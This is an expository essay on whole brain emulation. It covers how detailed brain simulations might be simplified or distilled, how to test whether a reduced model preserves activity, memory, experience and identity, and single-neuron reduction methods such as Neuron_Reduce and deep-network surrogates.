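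A surrogate discards everything inside the part it replaces except what it was trained to reproduce. It also needs a lot of training data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that even a purely data-driven model of the worm *C. elegans* would need almost ten times more recordings than exist. A detailed simulation can generate enough data, but producing an hour of it from the Blue Brain Project's 10-million-neuron circuit would use about $780,000 of electricity.

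In **distillation** of the whole brain, researchers run the detailed simulation through many situations and train a much smaller model to respond the same way. The smaller model need not contain neurons, so this method can reduce computation the most, but it also gives the weakest guarantee that the result will behave like the original simulation.

Much depends on what the small model learns from, because behaviour alone carries little information. Sandberg mentions estimates that conscious thought handles 40 bits per second or less. A year at that rate comes to about 1.3 billion bits, whereas the synapses in the test case store 2×10¹⁶ bits. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned.

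Training on the simulation's internal activity supplies far more information per second, but a small model still can't learn how a person changes over months unless somebody runs the detailed simulation for months. At Blue Brain's energy cost, one month takes trillions of dollars of electricity. Distilling a few seconds of behaviour is much easier. Companies already distil large AI models into small ones, but those large models are much cheaper to query.

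### Why the factors do not multiply

It is tempting to take a factor of 44 from event-driven updating, 100 from simpler neurons, 2 from lower precision and 10 from pruning, and announce a total of 88,000. The trouble is that most of these factors apply to only part of the work. If a fraction f of the computation becomes r times cheaper, the whole becomes cheaper by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/r).

For event-driven synapses, f is 0.979 and r is 800, which gives the factor of 44 found above. Suppose a simpler neuron model needs a hundredth of the computation. Used alone, it saves only 2%, because neurons are 2% of the work. After event-driven updating, neurons are 95% of the remaining work, so the same change reduces it by a further factor of 16. Together, the two changes cut the work by a factor of about 700. This is more than the product of their separate effects on the whole (about 45), but less than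 44 times 100 (4,400). Neither change affects the memory required, so the machine still needs some 34,000 chips.

Some savings also exclude each other. Event-driven updating needs a formula that gives the state after an idle period without computing the steps in between. A trained surrogate usually has no such formula, so it has to run at every step.

Errors combine too. Rounding, pruning and simpler neurons might each pass a test alone but together push a network into seizure-like activity or silence, and only a test of all of them combined can rule that out.

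### Scale separation

Every approximation depends on scale separation. The simplest example is a laser. It contains an enormous number of atoms, but near the point where it switches on, its light builds up slowly compared with the time the atoms take to settle. The atoms simply follow the light. Physicists can therefore describe the laser with one equation for the intensity of its light, n:

dn/dt = an − bn²

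Here a is amplification minus losses, and b describes the way strong light uses up the excited atoms. These two numbers replace all the detail about individual atoms.

Turbulence has no such gap between sizes, because large swirls break into smaller and smaller ones until friction stops them. An engineer who leaves out the small swirls has to guess their effect on the large ones, and a guess that works in a pipe may fail behind a wing. Tiny errors also grow until they spoil the forecast. Engineers can still predict averages, such as the drag on a car, without knowing where each swirl will be.

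A brain model may need only that kind of success. Sandberg cites work by Monteforte and Wolf, who found that networks of one simple neuron model lose about one bit of information per neuron with every spike. The exact pattern of future spikes in such a network soon becomes unpredictable, however detailed the model. Real brains are noisy too, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating any deviation smaller than the variation between repeated trials of the same brain. By that standard, small-scale detail matters only if it changes what the brain tends to do or learn.

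The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020) compares the problem to running old Nintendo games on a PC. The emulator has to reproduce the console's operations on bits, but it can ignore the quality of the silicon. Nobody yet knows whether a brain has a similar boundary between what must be reproduced and what can be ignored, or where it would lie.

### Jones's case for molecules

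In *Your mind will not be uploaded* (2014), the physicist Richard Jones argues that there is no reason to expect the brain to have a clean digital layer, one that could be simulated without the physical detail beneath it. No two phone processors are identical atom by atom, yet engineers can predict exactly what each will compute because they designed its circuits with sharp thresholds that keep the atomic differences from affecting the result. Nobody designed the brain, and its activity keeps rebuilding its own hardware as synapses grow and weaken.

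Jones then proposes that the basic unit of biological computing is the molecule. A protein can act as a logic gate, since its chemical activity depends on which other molecules have attached to it. Single-celled animals such as amoebas find food and avoid poisons using networks of such proteins, without any neurons. Neurons inherited this machinery and added electrical signals. To know a brain's state, one would therefore have to know where the relevant molecules are, how many there are and what condition each is in. No foreseeable computer could simulate all that. The Conversation's *Could we upload a brain to a computer* similarly argues that emulation is possible only if we can abstract the brain's logical operations from the molecular detail.

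Hanson answers in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that evolution does design things, and that its designs use modules and abstraction, as organs show. To work reliably, any system that processes signals must keep them from mixing with everything else going on inside it. A modeller only needs to find the few variables that carry signals and how each part transforms them. Random molecular motion is easy to imitate with random numbers, and some man-made chips also rewire themselves as they run. Hanson adds that Jones's reasoning would apply equally to muscles and lungs, yet engineers model organs without tracking molecules. Hanson's best example is the artificial ear, which about 200,000 people were using at the time.

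That example is weaker than it looks, because an artificial ear sends its signals to a living brain, which learns to interpret them. If engineers replaced the whole brain, there would be no living brain left to adapt.

Still, Jones's conclusion goes further than the evidence. A gas's behaviour also comes from its molecules, yet pressure and temperature describe it well enough for most purposes. A synapse could be simplified in the same way if a few slowly changing numbers captured its chemistry, but not if many separate molecular states each affect later behaviour. For signals lasting milliseconds, ion channel equations already replace individual proteins with averages. Learning is harder to simplify because it depends on chemical changes that last for hours or days. Jones's best-supported claim is that the settings of each synapse differ, change with use and cannot be measured by experiments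 on living brains. Researchers could read every setting from a detailed simulation, but the values would be correct only if someone had first entered the right ones.

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

The energy objection rests on Stiefel and Coggan's claim that equal intelligence requires equal computation, whatever the machine's design. They compare this to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same work whether a car or an ox does it. On their view, clever programming can't reduce the computation needed. They don't count success at chess or mazes as equal intelligence because those tasks are too narrow.

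By their figures, a thousandfold saving is too little. It would cut the corrected 78 terawatts for one real-time human brain to 78 gigawatts, which would still cost nearly $8 million an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Reaching $100 an hour would take a factor of about 80 million. Their belief that no such factor is possible rests mostly on the cart analogy. Physics fixes the work needed to move a cart, but nothing similar fixes the number of steps needed to reach an answer. Sandberg, replying to Krauss rather than to them, points out that sorting a thousand items takes a person an hour and a computer almost no time. The person's brain performs a vast number of operations in that hour, and nearly all of them are unnecessary for sorting.

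A physical limit that Sandberg discusses also counts against the thesis. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. (Sandberg's post uses less than half that value.) A brain running on 12 watts can therefore erase at most 4×10²¹ bits per second. The simulation behind Stiefel and Coggan's estimate, scaled up to a human brain, would take about 4×10²³ operations for one second of thought at the machine's rated speed. Even if the processors sat idle 99% of the time, the remaining 4×10²¹ operations would each handle dozens of bits. Some of the brain's chemistry may compute without erasing anything, so this isn't a proof, but it suggests that Stiefel and Coggan measured how much work a computer does to imitate a brain, which can be far more than the brain does itself.

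Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate separates the computation needed to match the brain's task performance from the computation needed to emulate it. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which might be very hard to write. A rough calculation gives a similar number: 170 trillion synapses, each receiving about one spike per second and needing a few operations per spike, come to somewhat under 10¹⁵. For emulation, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ for the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible.

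Carlsmith also doubts that the brain has a single FLOP/s "equivalent". Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* asks how many bricks would be equivalent to a steel bridge, which has no answer until someone says what the bricks are for. Stiefel and Coggan's "same amount of computation" has the same problem. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, the test case above could in principle need 14,000 times less computation, and a real-time model as detailed as the Fugaku mouse cortex two million times less, but the estimate doesn't show how to achieve either reduction.

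AI systems provided a more direct test in 2026. That August, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) described language models solving long-open problems "for a few thousand dollars of tokens". Spent entirely on electricity, $5,000 would buy 1.8×10¹¹ joules. At Stiefel and Coggan's rate, that is enough to simulate about two thousandths of a second of human thought, or about two seconds after their thousandfold saving. The price of tokens may not cover the full cost of training, but training is a one-time cost, and Stiefel and Coggan's estimate is for running a mind.

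Even *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), a sceptical essay from that month, lists such results. In May, an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture, which geometers had tried to settle for about 80 years. Anthropic followed in July with two AI-derived results in cryptanalysis, and OpenAI followed in August with ten new results in mathematics.

Research mathematics is among the hardest things people do. Stiefel and Coggan could call it one more limited domain, like chess, but they would need a better reason to leave it out of a definition of intelligence than the amount of electricity the AI systems used. The equal-computation thesis is therefore a poor reason to reject premise 2. The AI results don't establish the premise either, because engineers trained those systems largely on human writing and did not derive them from a simulated brain.

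## What it means for a reduced model to preserve cognition

An employer might want a reduced model that does a job, while someone hoping to live on as a copy would also want it to remember their life and have experiences. A simplification can keep some of these and lose others, so researchers have to decide what the model must keep before they can test it.

### What a reduction might keep

Sandberg and Bostrom listed success criteria for emulations. The first few cover the scan and the database engineers make from it. The rest describe properties that a reduced model might keep or lose.

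| What might survive | 2008 criterion | How researchers could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns of spikes | 3. Functional brain emulation | Compare activity, for example in waking and deep sleep |
| The capacity to learn | 4. Species-generic emulation | Teach both models something new and compare their progress |
| One person's memories and character | 5. Individual emulation | Compare memories, skills and habits with the original's |
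| Performance on tasks | 6a. Social role-fit emulation | Give the model the job, or see whether acquaintances can tell it from the person |
| Conscious experience | 6b. Mind emulation | No agreed test |
| Personal identity | 6c. Personal identity emulation | No test; the answer depends on the right theory of identity |

The criteria get harder roughly in order for engineers who build a brain model up from a scan, but a reduced model can meet later criteria without meeting earlier ones. A program distilled from a lawyer's brain might draft contracts well enough to meet criterion 6a but fail criterion 3 because it contains no neurons. It might also fail criterion 4, since learning depends on the brain's chemistry as well as its wiring, and a test of its current skills would not reveal that it had lost the ability to learn.

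Under criterion 5, an emulation must be more similar to the original brain than to any other, and it must retain most of the original person's memories and skills. A copy that had forgotten half of someone's life might still resemble that person more than it resembled anyone else, but it would fail the second requirement.

### Same outputs, different workings

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal distinction between simulating a system and emulating it. Suppose a system has state x, receives input I and produces output O:

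x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The first system has a rule f that gives its next state and a rule g that gives its output. A second system has its own state X and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the two systems' states are matched one to one. Gauss's formula for adding the numbers from 1 to 100 simulates the long addition because both give 5,050, but it doesn't emulate the long addition because it skips the running totals.

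Taken literally, this definition rules out almost every reduced model. A model with fewer variables has fewer possible states, so the states cannot match one to one. A looser condition lets many detailed states correspond to one simplified state. Let φ be the rule that simplifies a state, perhaps by keeping each neuron's spikes and discarding the voltages in its dendrites. The reduced model then follows the same dynamics at the coarser level if

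φ(f(I, x)) ≈ F(I, φ(x))

In words, advancing the detailed simulation one step and then simplifying gives about the same result as simplifying first and then advancing the reduced model. The formula expresses scale separation, because it holds only if the discarded details have little effect on what the remaining variables do next. A reduced model that satisfies it is still an emulation, at a coarser level.

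A distilled model need not satisfy any condition of this kind, because its training may reward only the right outputs. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the internal workings of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter model trained to match its outputs. Both can continue a sequence of numbers, but the distilled model does in one layer what the original does in two, and it has no counterpart to a component the original uses to detect repeated items. It also depends more heavily on the components it has. Disabling the one that detects numbers cut the original's margin in favour of the right answer by 33%, and the distilled model's by 88%.

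Similar performance did not guarantee similar internal workings either. On the same task, the language model BERT and its distilled version performed more alike than the GPT-2 pair did, yet they scored lower on Haskins and Adams's measure of internal similarity (0.89 against 0.95).

Training can narrow this gap. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes training the small model to match the large one's internal components as well as its outputs, and reports better performance than matching outputs alone. *Research Report*, the web version of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, sets a stricter minimum for brain models. It requires a brain emulation to include nearly all the neurons, at least as point neurons, with connections that follow an accurate map. A whole brain distilled into another kind of network would not meet this definition, even if it behaved just like the original.

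### Why exact agreement is the wrong test

Another problem with the formal definition of simulation is that the detailed simulation might not match even a second run of itself. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, used the Blue Brain Project's model of a piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons. They saved the model's complete state and resumed it twice, with different random numbers for noise such as synapses failing to release their chemical. Within 20 milliseconds, the average voltage difference between the two runs had passed half its eventual size. When they instead used the same random numbers in both runs and added a single spike to one neuron in one of them, the runs still drifted apart, but more slowly.

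Systems that amplify tiny differences in this way are chaotic. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) notes that just running the same code on a different number of processors can give completely different details after a few time steps, while long-run statistics stay the same. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard therefore tolerates any deviation smaller than the brain's own noise.

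Some brain activity is predictable despite chaos. When Nolte and colleagues fed their model signals recorded from a rat's brain as its whiskers moved, a small group of neurons fired at almost the same moments in every run. Tests that use such inputs are stricter than tests of idle activity, because the runs vary less, which makes errors easier to detect.

### The noise-level test

The softer standard can be written as an inequality. Let D and D′ be two runs of the detailed simulation with the same starting state and inputs but different random noise, and let R be a run of the reduced model. Let d(A, B) be the difference between two runs on some measure, such as the number of spikes. The reduced model passes on that measure if, on average,

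d(R, D) ≤ d(D, D′)

Suppose researchers show each model the same picture three times and count the spikes in a small group of neurons. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Spikes in three runs | Average difference from the detailed runs | Average difference between its own runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed simulation | 97, 100, 106 | – | 6.0 |
| Reduced model A | 98, 101, 107 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
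| Reduced model B | 110, 112, 114 | 11.0 | 2.7 |
| Reduced model C | 101, 101, 101 | 3.3 | 0 |

The detailed runs differ from one another by 6 spikes on average. Model A passes and model B fails. Model C scores best, although it gives the same response every time. A model that always produces the average response will generally pass, because the average is closer to a typical run than typical runs are to each other. Researchers should also check that two runs of the reduced model differ about as much as two detailed runs do.

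Engineers already use a version of this test when they move a brain model to new hardware. *neuroAIx-Framework* describes a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips that ran a standard model of a cortical circuit with 77,169 neurons. In 15 minutes of simulated time, the cluster produced 222.5 million spikes, 0.46% more than the reference program. Two random initialisations of the model on the same system could differ by more than 1%, so the cluster passed on this measure. Its developers then compared firing rates, the regularity of spikes and the correlations between neurons with the range from ten reference runs. *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* (Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues, 2018) had set out statistical methods for such comparisons.

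This baseline is too lenient, though, for copying a particular person. The random initialisations differ in their connections as well as their noise, so they are more like the brains of different animals than like two runs of one brain. A copy could pass such a test while differing from the original as much as a stranger does. To test for an individual's memories, researchers would have to keep the connections fixed and change only the noise.

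In *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks Are Robust Against Low Synaptic Weight Resolution*, Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021) replaced the strength of every synapse in the same cortical circuit with the average for its type. The firing statistics differed from the original's by no more than those of two random versions of the network differ from each other. The replacement was harmless because the strengths were random and stored nothing. In a brain that had learned something, the same simplification could erase what the synapses stored and still pass this test of firing statistics.

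A reduced model can also pass a test by coincidence. Dasbach and colleagues restricted connection strengths to a few evenly spaced values in a version of the circuit where all neurons of the same type received the same number of inputs. In several groups of neurons, the circuit passed with three values but failed with four, because the spacing for three happened to preserve the spread of the original strengths. When they chose the spacing to preserve that spread, two values were enough.

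The measures therefore have to cover whatever the reduction is supposed to keep. According to *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations*, modellers usually judge a network either by how well it does a task or by its activity. Dasbach and colleagues warn that task performance and activity generally don't predict each other. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) recommend a broad battery that includes firing statistics, standard tests of memory, planning, language and movement, and questions about the person's own past. The copy's results should match the person's, including the poor ones, so a dyslexic person's copy should be dyslexic too. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient.

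The inequality also applies to these measures. If two runs of the detailed simulation give the same answers to 97 of 100 questions about its past, the reduced model should agree with a detailed run about as often. Linssen and Koene point out that becoming an upload might change someone's personality, which would confound a comparison with the living person. Comparing a reduced model with a detailed simulation avoids this problem, because both are uploads.

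### Gold standards and slow drift

Researchers can restart a detailed brain simulation from the same state as many times as their computing budget allows, which they cannot do with a living brain. This makes the simulation useful as Sandberg and Bostrom's "gold standard", the reference for comparison as researchers simplify one ingredient at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest combining predictions of neural activity and tests of behaviour with experiments that switch particular neurons on or off. In software, researchers could silence the same neurons in the detailed and reduced models and see whether the effects match. This would expose differences that ordinary use might never reveal, like those between GPT-2 and its distilled version.

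In a related project, Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, researchers try to reconstruct artificial circuits from data. The circuits' workings are completely known, and the organisers score the reconstructions on structure, behaviour and dynamics.

Researchers need to compare every simplified model with the original detailed simulation, not only with the model before it, because small differences can add up. Ten successive simplifications could each pass the noise-level test against the previous model, yet the tenth model could differ from the original by as much as ten times the noise level.

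Tests can also be too short, partly because a brief recording contains too little data. In Dasbach and colleagues' simulations, five minutes was enough to measure the distribution of firing rates. The measured distribution of correlations between neurons was still changing after 40 minutes, even though the network itself had settled within about a second. A reduced model with the wrong correlations might therefore pass a test that is too short to measure them well.

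Other errors grow with time. Suppose a rounding error weakens every synapse by 0.01% an hour. In a one-hour test, noise would probably hide the effect, but after a year the synapses would have lost 58% of their strength. *Towards a Bio-Inspired Real-Time Neuromorphic Cerebellum* reports a mild real example from a small test. Firing rates on a neuromorphic machine stayed within 1.2 spikes per second of the reference program's, but small arithmetic errors in the neurons' voltages caused behaviour to diverge over time.

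Trained surrogates can also settle into the wrong long-run behaviour. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) tested neural networks that had learned the rules of chaotic systems from data. When the training data were noisy, the standard method produced models with increasingly inaccurate long-run statistics. Two other training methods largely corrected this. An equivalent failure in a brain model might be a mood that slowly settles at a level the original person never had. Linssen and Koene suggest that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it.

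Drift matters most in learning, which hardware tests often leave out. For example, *A System-on-Chip Based Hybrid Neuromorphic Compute Node Architecture for Reproducible Hyper-Real-Time Simulations* describes a network that learned for an hour of simulated time. Its developers then switched plasticity off before comparing the new hardware with the reference. This tests whether the hardware reproduces a trained network's activity, but not whether the network would go on learning in the same way.

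For a whole human brain at compartment-model detail, a direct comparison over even a month would use the $5.6 trillion of electricity calculated earlier. Researchers would have to rely on long tests of small pieces and comparisons between the reduced model and ordinary people. They would notice if a copy became confused or stopped forming memories after a simulated year, even without a detailed simulation for comparison, but they could easily miss a subtler change of character.

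### Would a reduced model have experiences?

Even if a model passed all of these tests, people could still disagree about whether it feels anything. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimate was a 90% chance that computer systems can in principle have subjective experience, and participants rated brain simulations as the most likely kind to have it. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. The rating also gives little guidance on how far one can simplify a brain simulation before the rating no longer applies.

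The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that experience would survive a change of material. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If chips cannot support experience, it must either vanish at a single replacement or fade along the way. A sudden disappearance seems arbitrary, since no single neuron is that important. If experience fades, at some stage the person will see a dull pink but sincerely report bright red, although nothing is wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that experience depends on a system's fine-grained organisation, meaning how its parts affect one another.

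Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers replies that these patients have impaired reasoning, while the person whose neurons are replaced with chips does not.

This argument supports exact simplifications and accurate surrogates for single neurons. It probably extends to approximations that pass the noise-level test, because the person would say only things they might have said anyway. It gives less support as the replaced blocks get larger. If one distilled network replaces the whole brain, no part of the original reasoning remains intact, so the result need not be a rational person who is mistaken about what they see. Chalmers's conclusion covers only systems that keep the fine-grained organisation, and a distilled network may not keep it.

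Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses an imagined lookup table to show how little we can infer from outputs alone. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length, such as an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and gives its next line. It could talk as well as a person, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking. Block was writing about intelligence, but the example applies at least as strongly to experience.

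No one could build Block's machine. If the other speaker had just ten possible remarks at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A distilled model is far too small to store its answers this way and must compute most of them. Block's example therefore does not show that distilled models lack minds, though it does show that matching behaviour is not enough to preserve cognition and that how a model produces its answers matters. The example is no objection to small tables inside a simulation, such as a list of how fast an ion channel opens at each voltage, because the neurons still interact as before.

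**Integrated information theory**, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, ties experience to physical cause and effect inside a system. Its measure, Φ, is roughly how much of that cause and effect would be lost if the system were divided in the least damaging way. Φ is zero for a feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output. When an ordinary computer simulates a brain, the theory applies to the computer's physical circuits, not the simulated neurons. Tononi and Christof Koch therefore argue in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015) that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on such a computer would not be conscious.

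If integrated information theory is right, simplifying the software loses no experience, because the detailed simulation had none. On a neuromorphic chip with a physical circuit for every neuron, pruning might alter experience even if the deleted connection never carried a signal, because Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, depends on what the parts could do as well as on what they are doing. The theory also has awkward consequences. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

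*The unfolding argument* (2019), by Adrien Doerig and colleagues, challenges integrated information theory. In a recurrent network, signals loop back, as they do in the brain. For any limited period, one can "unfold" the loops into a longer feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The theory implies that the recurrent network may be conscious but the unfolded one cannot be. Experiments on consciousness can't test this difference, because they rely on what subjects say and do, and the two networks behave identically. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or untestable.

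In a 2020 reply, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues objected that this treats outputs as the only evidence, when researchers can also start from their own experience. Marius Usher argued in 2021 that the two networks are equivalent only in a narrow sense, because they would react differently to damage. GPT-2 and its distilled version support the general point that damage can reveal differences that don't show up in outputs, but they don't show which differences matter for experience.

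Unfolding does not save computation, since simulating one second in steps of a tenth of a millisecond would need 10,000 copies of the network, one for each step. But if the unfolding argument is sound, no experiment could favour the detailed simulation over a distilled model with the same outputs. This would not show that the distilled model is conscious, so anyone who cares about experience has some reason to prefer surrogates for single neurons to whole-brain distillation, even where distillation would save more computation.

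### Would it be the same person?

If the reduced model is conscious and remembers the original person's life, there is still the question of whether it is the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine that scans and destroys someone's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He argues that there is no deep further fact about whether the replica is the same person, and that what matters in survival is psychological connection through memories, intentions and character traits, whatever causes it. On this view, two copies can each have everything that matters in survival, even though they cannot both be identical to the original, since they are not identical to each other.

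Parfit's view would allow any method of reduction, including distillation, if it preserved enough of the person's psychology. Invented memories would not count, because a plausible childhood generated by the model has no connection to the person's real one.

Psychological connection comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong when the number of direct connections is at least half the number that normally hold from one day to the next. Suppose each round of simplification loses a random tenth of the remaining memories and traits. Each version is strongly connected to the one before it, but after seven rounds only 48% of the original memories and traits are left. On Parfit's view, what mattered is lost gradually, and the person need not cease to exist at any particular round.

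Others think no copy would preserve the person. Bernard Williams, in *The Self and the Future* (1970), imagines someone being told that they will be tortured tomorrow, after all their memories are replaced with another person's. Most people would still be afraid, which suggests that they expect to go wherever their body goes. Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that people are living organisms. A program is not an organism, so on Olson's view even the first detailed simulation is not the person, and no reduction method could change that.

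In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argues that a person continues as their "closest continuer", the later thing that most closely continues them, provided it is close enough. Identity therefore depends on what else exists. While the detailed simulation is running, it is presumably closer to the original than the reduced model is. If engineers switched the simulation off, the reduced model might become the closest continuer without changing. Many people find it hard to believe that survival could depend on what happens to a different computer.

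The first human emulation may combine data from many people, as Schons expects, in which case there would be no original person whose survival was in question. But the detailed simulation might have months of its own memories by the time the reduced model was ready, and switching it off to save money would raise the same question about its survival.

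## Evidence from single neurons

A single neuron is the smallest useful test of premises 2 and 3. An ordinary computer can run a detailed model of one cell, so researchers can give the detailed and reduced versions the same inputs and compare every spike. They have made simulated neurons run thousands of times faster, but much of the speedup comes from graphics chips. Reduced models that keep the effects of the dendrites need perhaps a few hundred times less arithmetic.

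### The equations

Most detailed models build on equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, after measuring electric currents in the giant axon of a squid. The voltage V across a patch of membrane follows

C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)

Here C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the current coming in. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the conductance when all channels of that type are open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, from 0 to 1. Each follows an equation of the form

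dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V)n

where α and β are the rates of opening and closing, which depend on the voltage. A rise in voltage opens the sodium gates (m), sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. Slower gates then shut off the sodium (h) and let potassium out (n), which ends the spike.

A compartment model solves equations like these for every piece of the cell, usually with more types of channel. Each piece also exchanges current with its neighbours in proportion to the voltage difference between them.

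The integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest point neuron, has no channels and only one variable:

τ dV/dt = −(V − Vrest) + RI

R is the membrane's resistance, τ sets the speed of the leak, and the program resets V after each spike.

Izhikevich's model adds a second variable, u, which slows the cell down after it fires:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Voltage is in millivolts and time in milliseconds. When v reaches 30, the program records a spike, sets v to c and adds d to u. Different values of a, b, c and d imitate different cells. For example, changing c from −65 to −50 and d from 8 to 2 turns a neuron that fires steadily into one that fires in bursts.

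This model takes 13 operations per one-millisecond step: eight to update v, four to update u and one to check for a spike. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations need shorter steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, and each step takes about 120 operations because the gates' rates contain exponentials. Simulating one millisecond therefore takes about 1,200 operations, roughly 90 times as many as this model needs. Sandberg cites this difference in *Energetics of the brain and AI*.

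That saving depends on the time step. If Izhikevich's model also needed steps of 0.1 milliseconds to be accurate, it would take about 150 operations per millisecond, and the saving would be only a factor of 8. This may help explain the higher counts that Zanichelli and colleagues report.

Both figures are also for a neuron modeled as a single compartment. Izhikevich's model can imitate many firing patterns, but it has no dendrites, so it can't capture how an input's effect on a real neuron depends on where it arrives. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023) describes branches as semi-independent units that process their own inputs before passing a signal to the cell body. In many cortical neurons, sensory signals arrive mainly on the branches near the cell body, and signals from higher brain areas arrive on the distant ones.

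A major reason for this local processing is the NMDA receptor, a channel found at many synapses. It passes current only if a chemical signal has arrived and the local voltage is already raised. Ten signals that reach one branch together can therefore have a much larger effect than ten signals scattered over the cell. A strong enough cluster of signals sets off an NMDA spike, a local voltage surge that lasts tens of milliseconds. Branches can also produce much briefer sodium spikes. A reduced model has to reproduce the effect of these events on the cell's output, even if it does not simulate the branches.

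### Simplifying the dendrites

One approach keeps Hodgkin–Huxley-style equations but uses fewer compartments. *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* (Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues, 2020) presents Neuron_Reduce, a program that replaces each main dendrite and all its branches with a single cylinder. The cylinder has the same membrane properties as the original, and the program chooses its length and diameter to preserve the effect of distant inputs on the cell body.

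For a steady current, the voltage produced at the cell-body end, per unit of current injected at distance X along the cylinder, is

R(X) = R∞ cosh(L − X) / sinh L

where L is the cylinder's length and R∞ depends on its diameter. Lengths are in units of the length constant, the distance over which a steady voltage falls by 63% in a long cable. Suppose a current injected at the base of a dendrite raises the voltage there by 10 millivolts, and the same current at the farthest tip raises the voltage at the base by 2.7 millivolts. The ratio of the two is cosh L, so L is about 2. The 10-millivolt response then fixes the diameter.

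The program moves every synapse and ion channel to the point on the cylinder where it has the same effect on the cell body as before. Synapses of the same type that end up in one compartment share a single set of equations, but each still receives spikes at its own times.

Amsalem and colleagues tested the method on a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large excitatory neuron in the rat's cortex, and reduced the number of compartments from 642 to 50. With 10,000 synapses, simulating 50 seconds of activity took 69 seconds of computer time instead of 2,906, a 42-fold speedup. The speedup reached about 250-fold in the largest tests, partly because the detailed model no longer fitted in the processor's fast memory. Both versions ran in the same simulator, so the speedup came from a reduction in work rather than a change of hardware.

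The reduced cell fired 11.3 times per second and the detailed cell 11.8 times. The two scored 0.8 for spike coincidence, on a scale where 0 means no spikes coincide and 1 means all do. They scored 0.71 with inputs from a Blue Brain circuit. In a wider test on 88 cell models of eight types, average scores by type ranged from 0.43 to 0.86.

When the synapses had NMDA receptors, the match was poor at low firing rates and improved considerably above about 7 spikes per second. Neurons average about 3 spikes per second at most, so the reduced model is least reliable at the rates where neurons probably spend most of their time.

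The cause is that merging branches replaces their different voltages with a single voltage close to their average. Larger events can survive this. The reduced cell still produced a calcium spike in its main upper dendrite, which set off a burst of spikes at the cell body. It could also distinguish the order in which 12 synapses fired, although its responses were up to about 5 millivolts too large on average. Very local sodium spikes disappear, and Amsalem and colleagues advise modelling the full tree if these matter. A later tool, *DendroTweaks*, lets users collapse chosen parts of the tree and leave the rest intact.

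### Replacing the cell with a neural network

A surrogate can leave out the cell's anatomy. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks on the inputs and outputs of a detailed model of a layer 5 cell. They sent random spikes at varying rates to synapses all over the model's dendrites and recorded its voltage and output spikes. The networks had to predict the voltage and output spikes at each millisecond from the recent input.

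One artificial unit was enough to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron. The detailed layer 5 cell needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each, but once its NMDA receptors were removed, a single hidden layer of 128 units did equally well. The 2021 journal version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* gives five to eight layers for the full cell and again one hidden layer without NMDA receptors.

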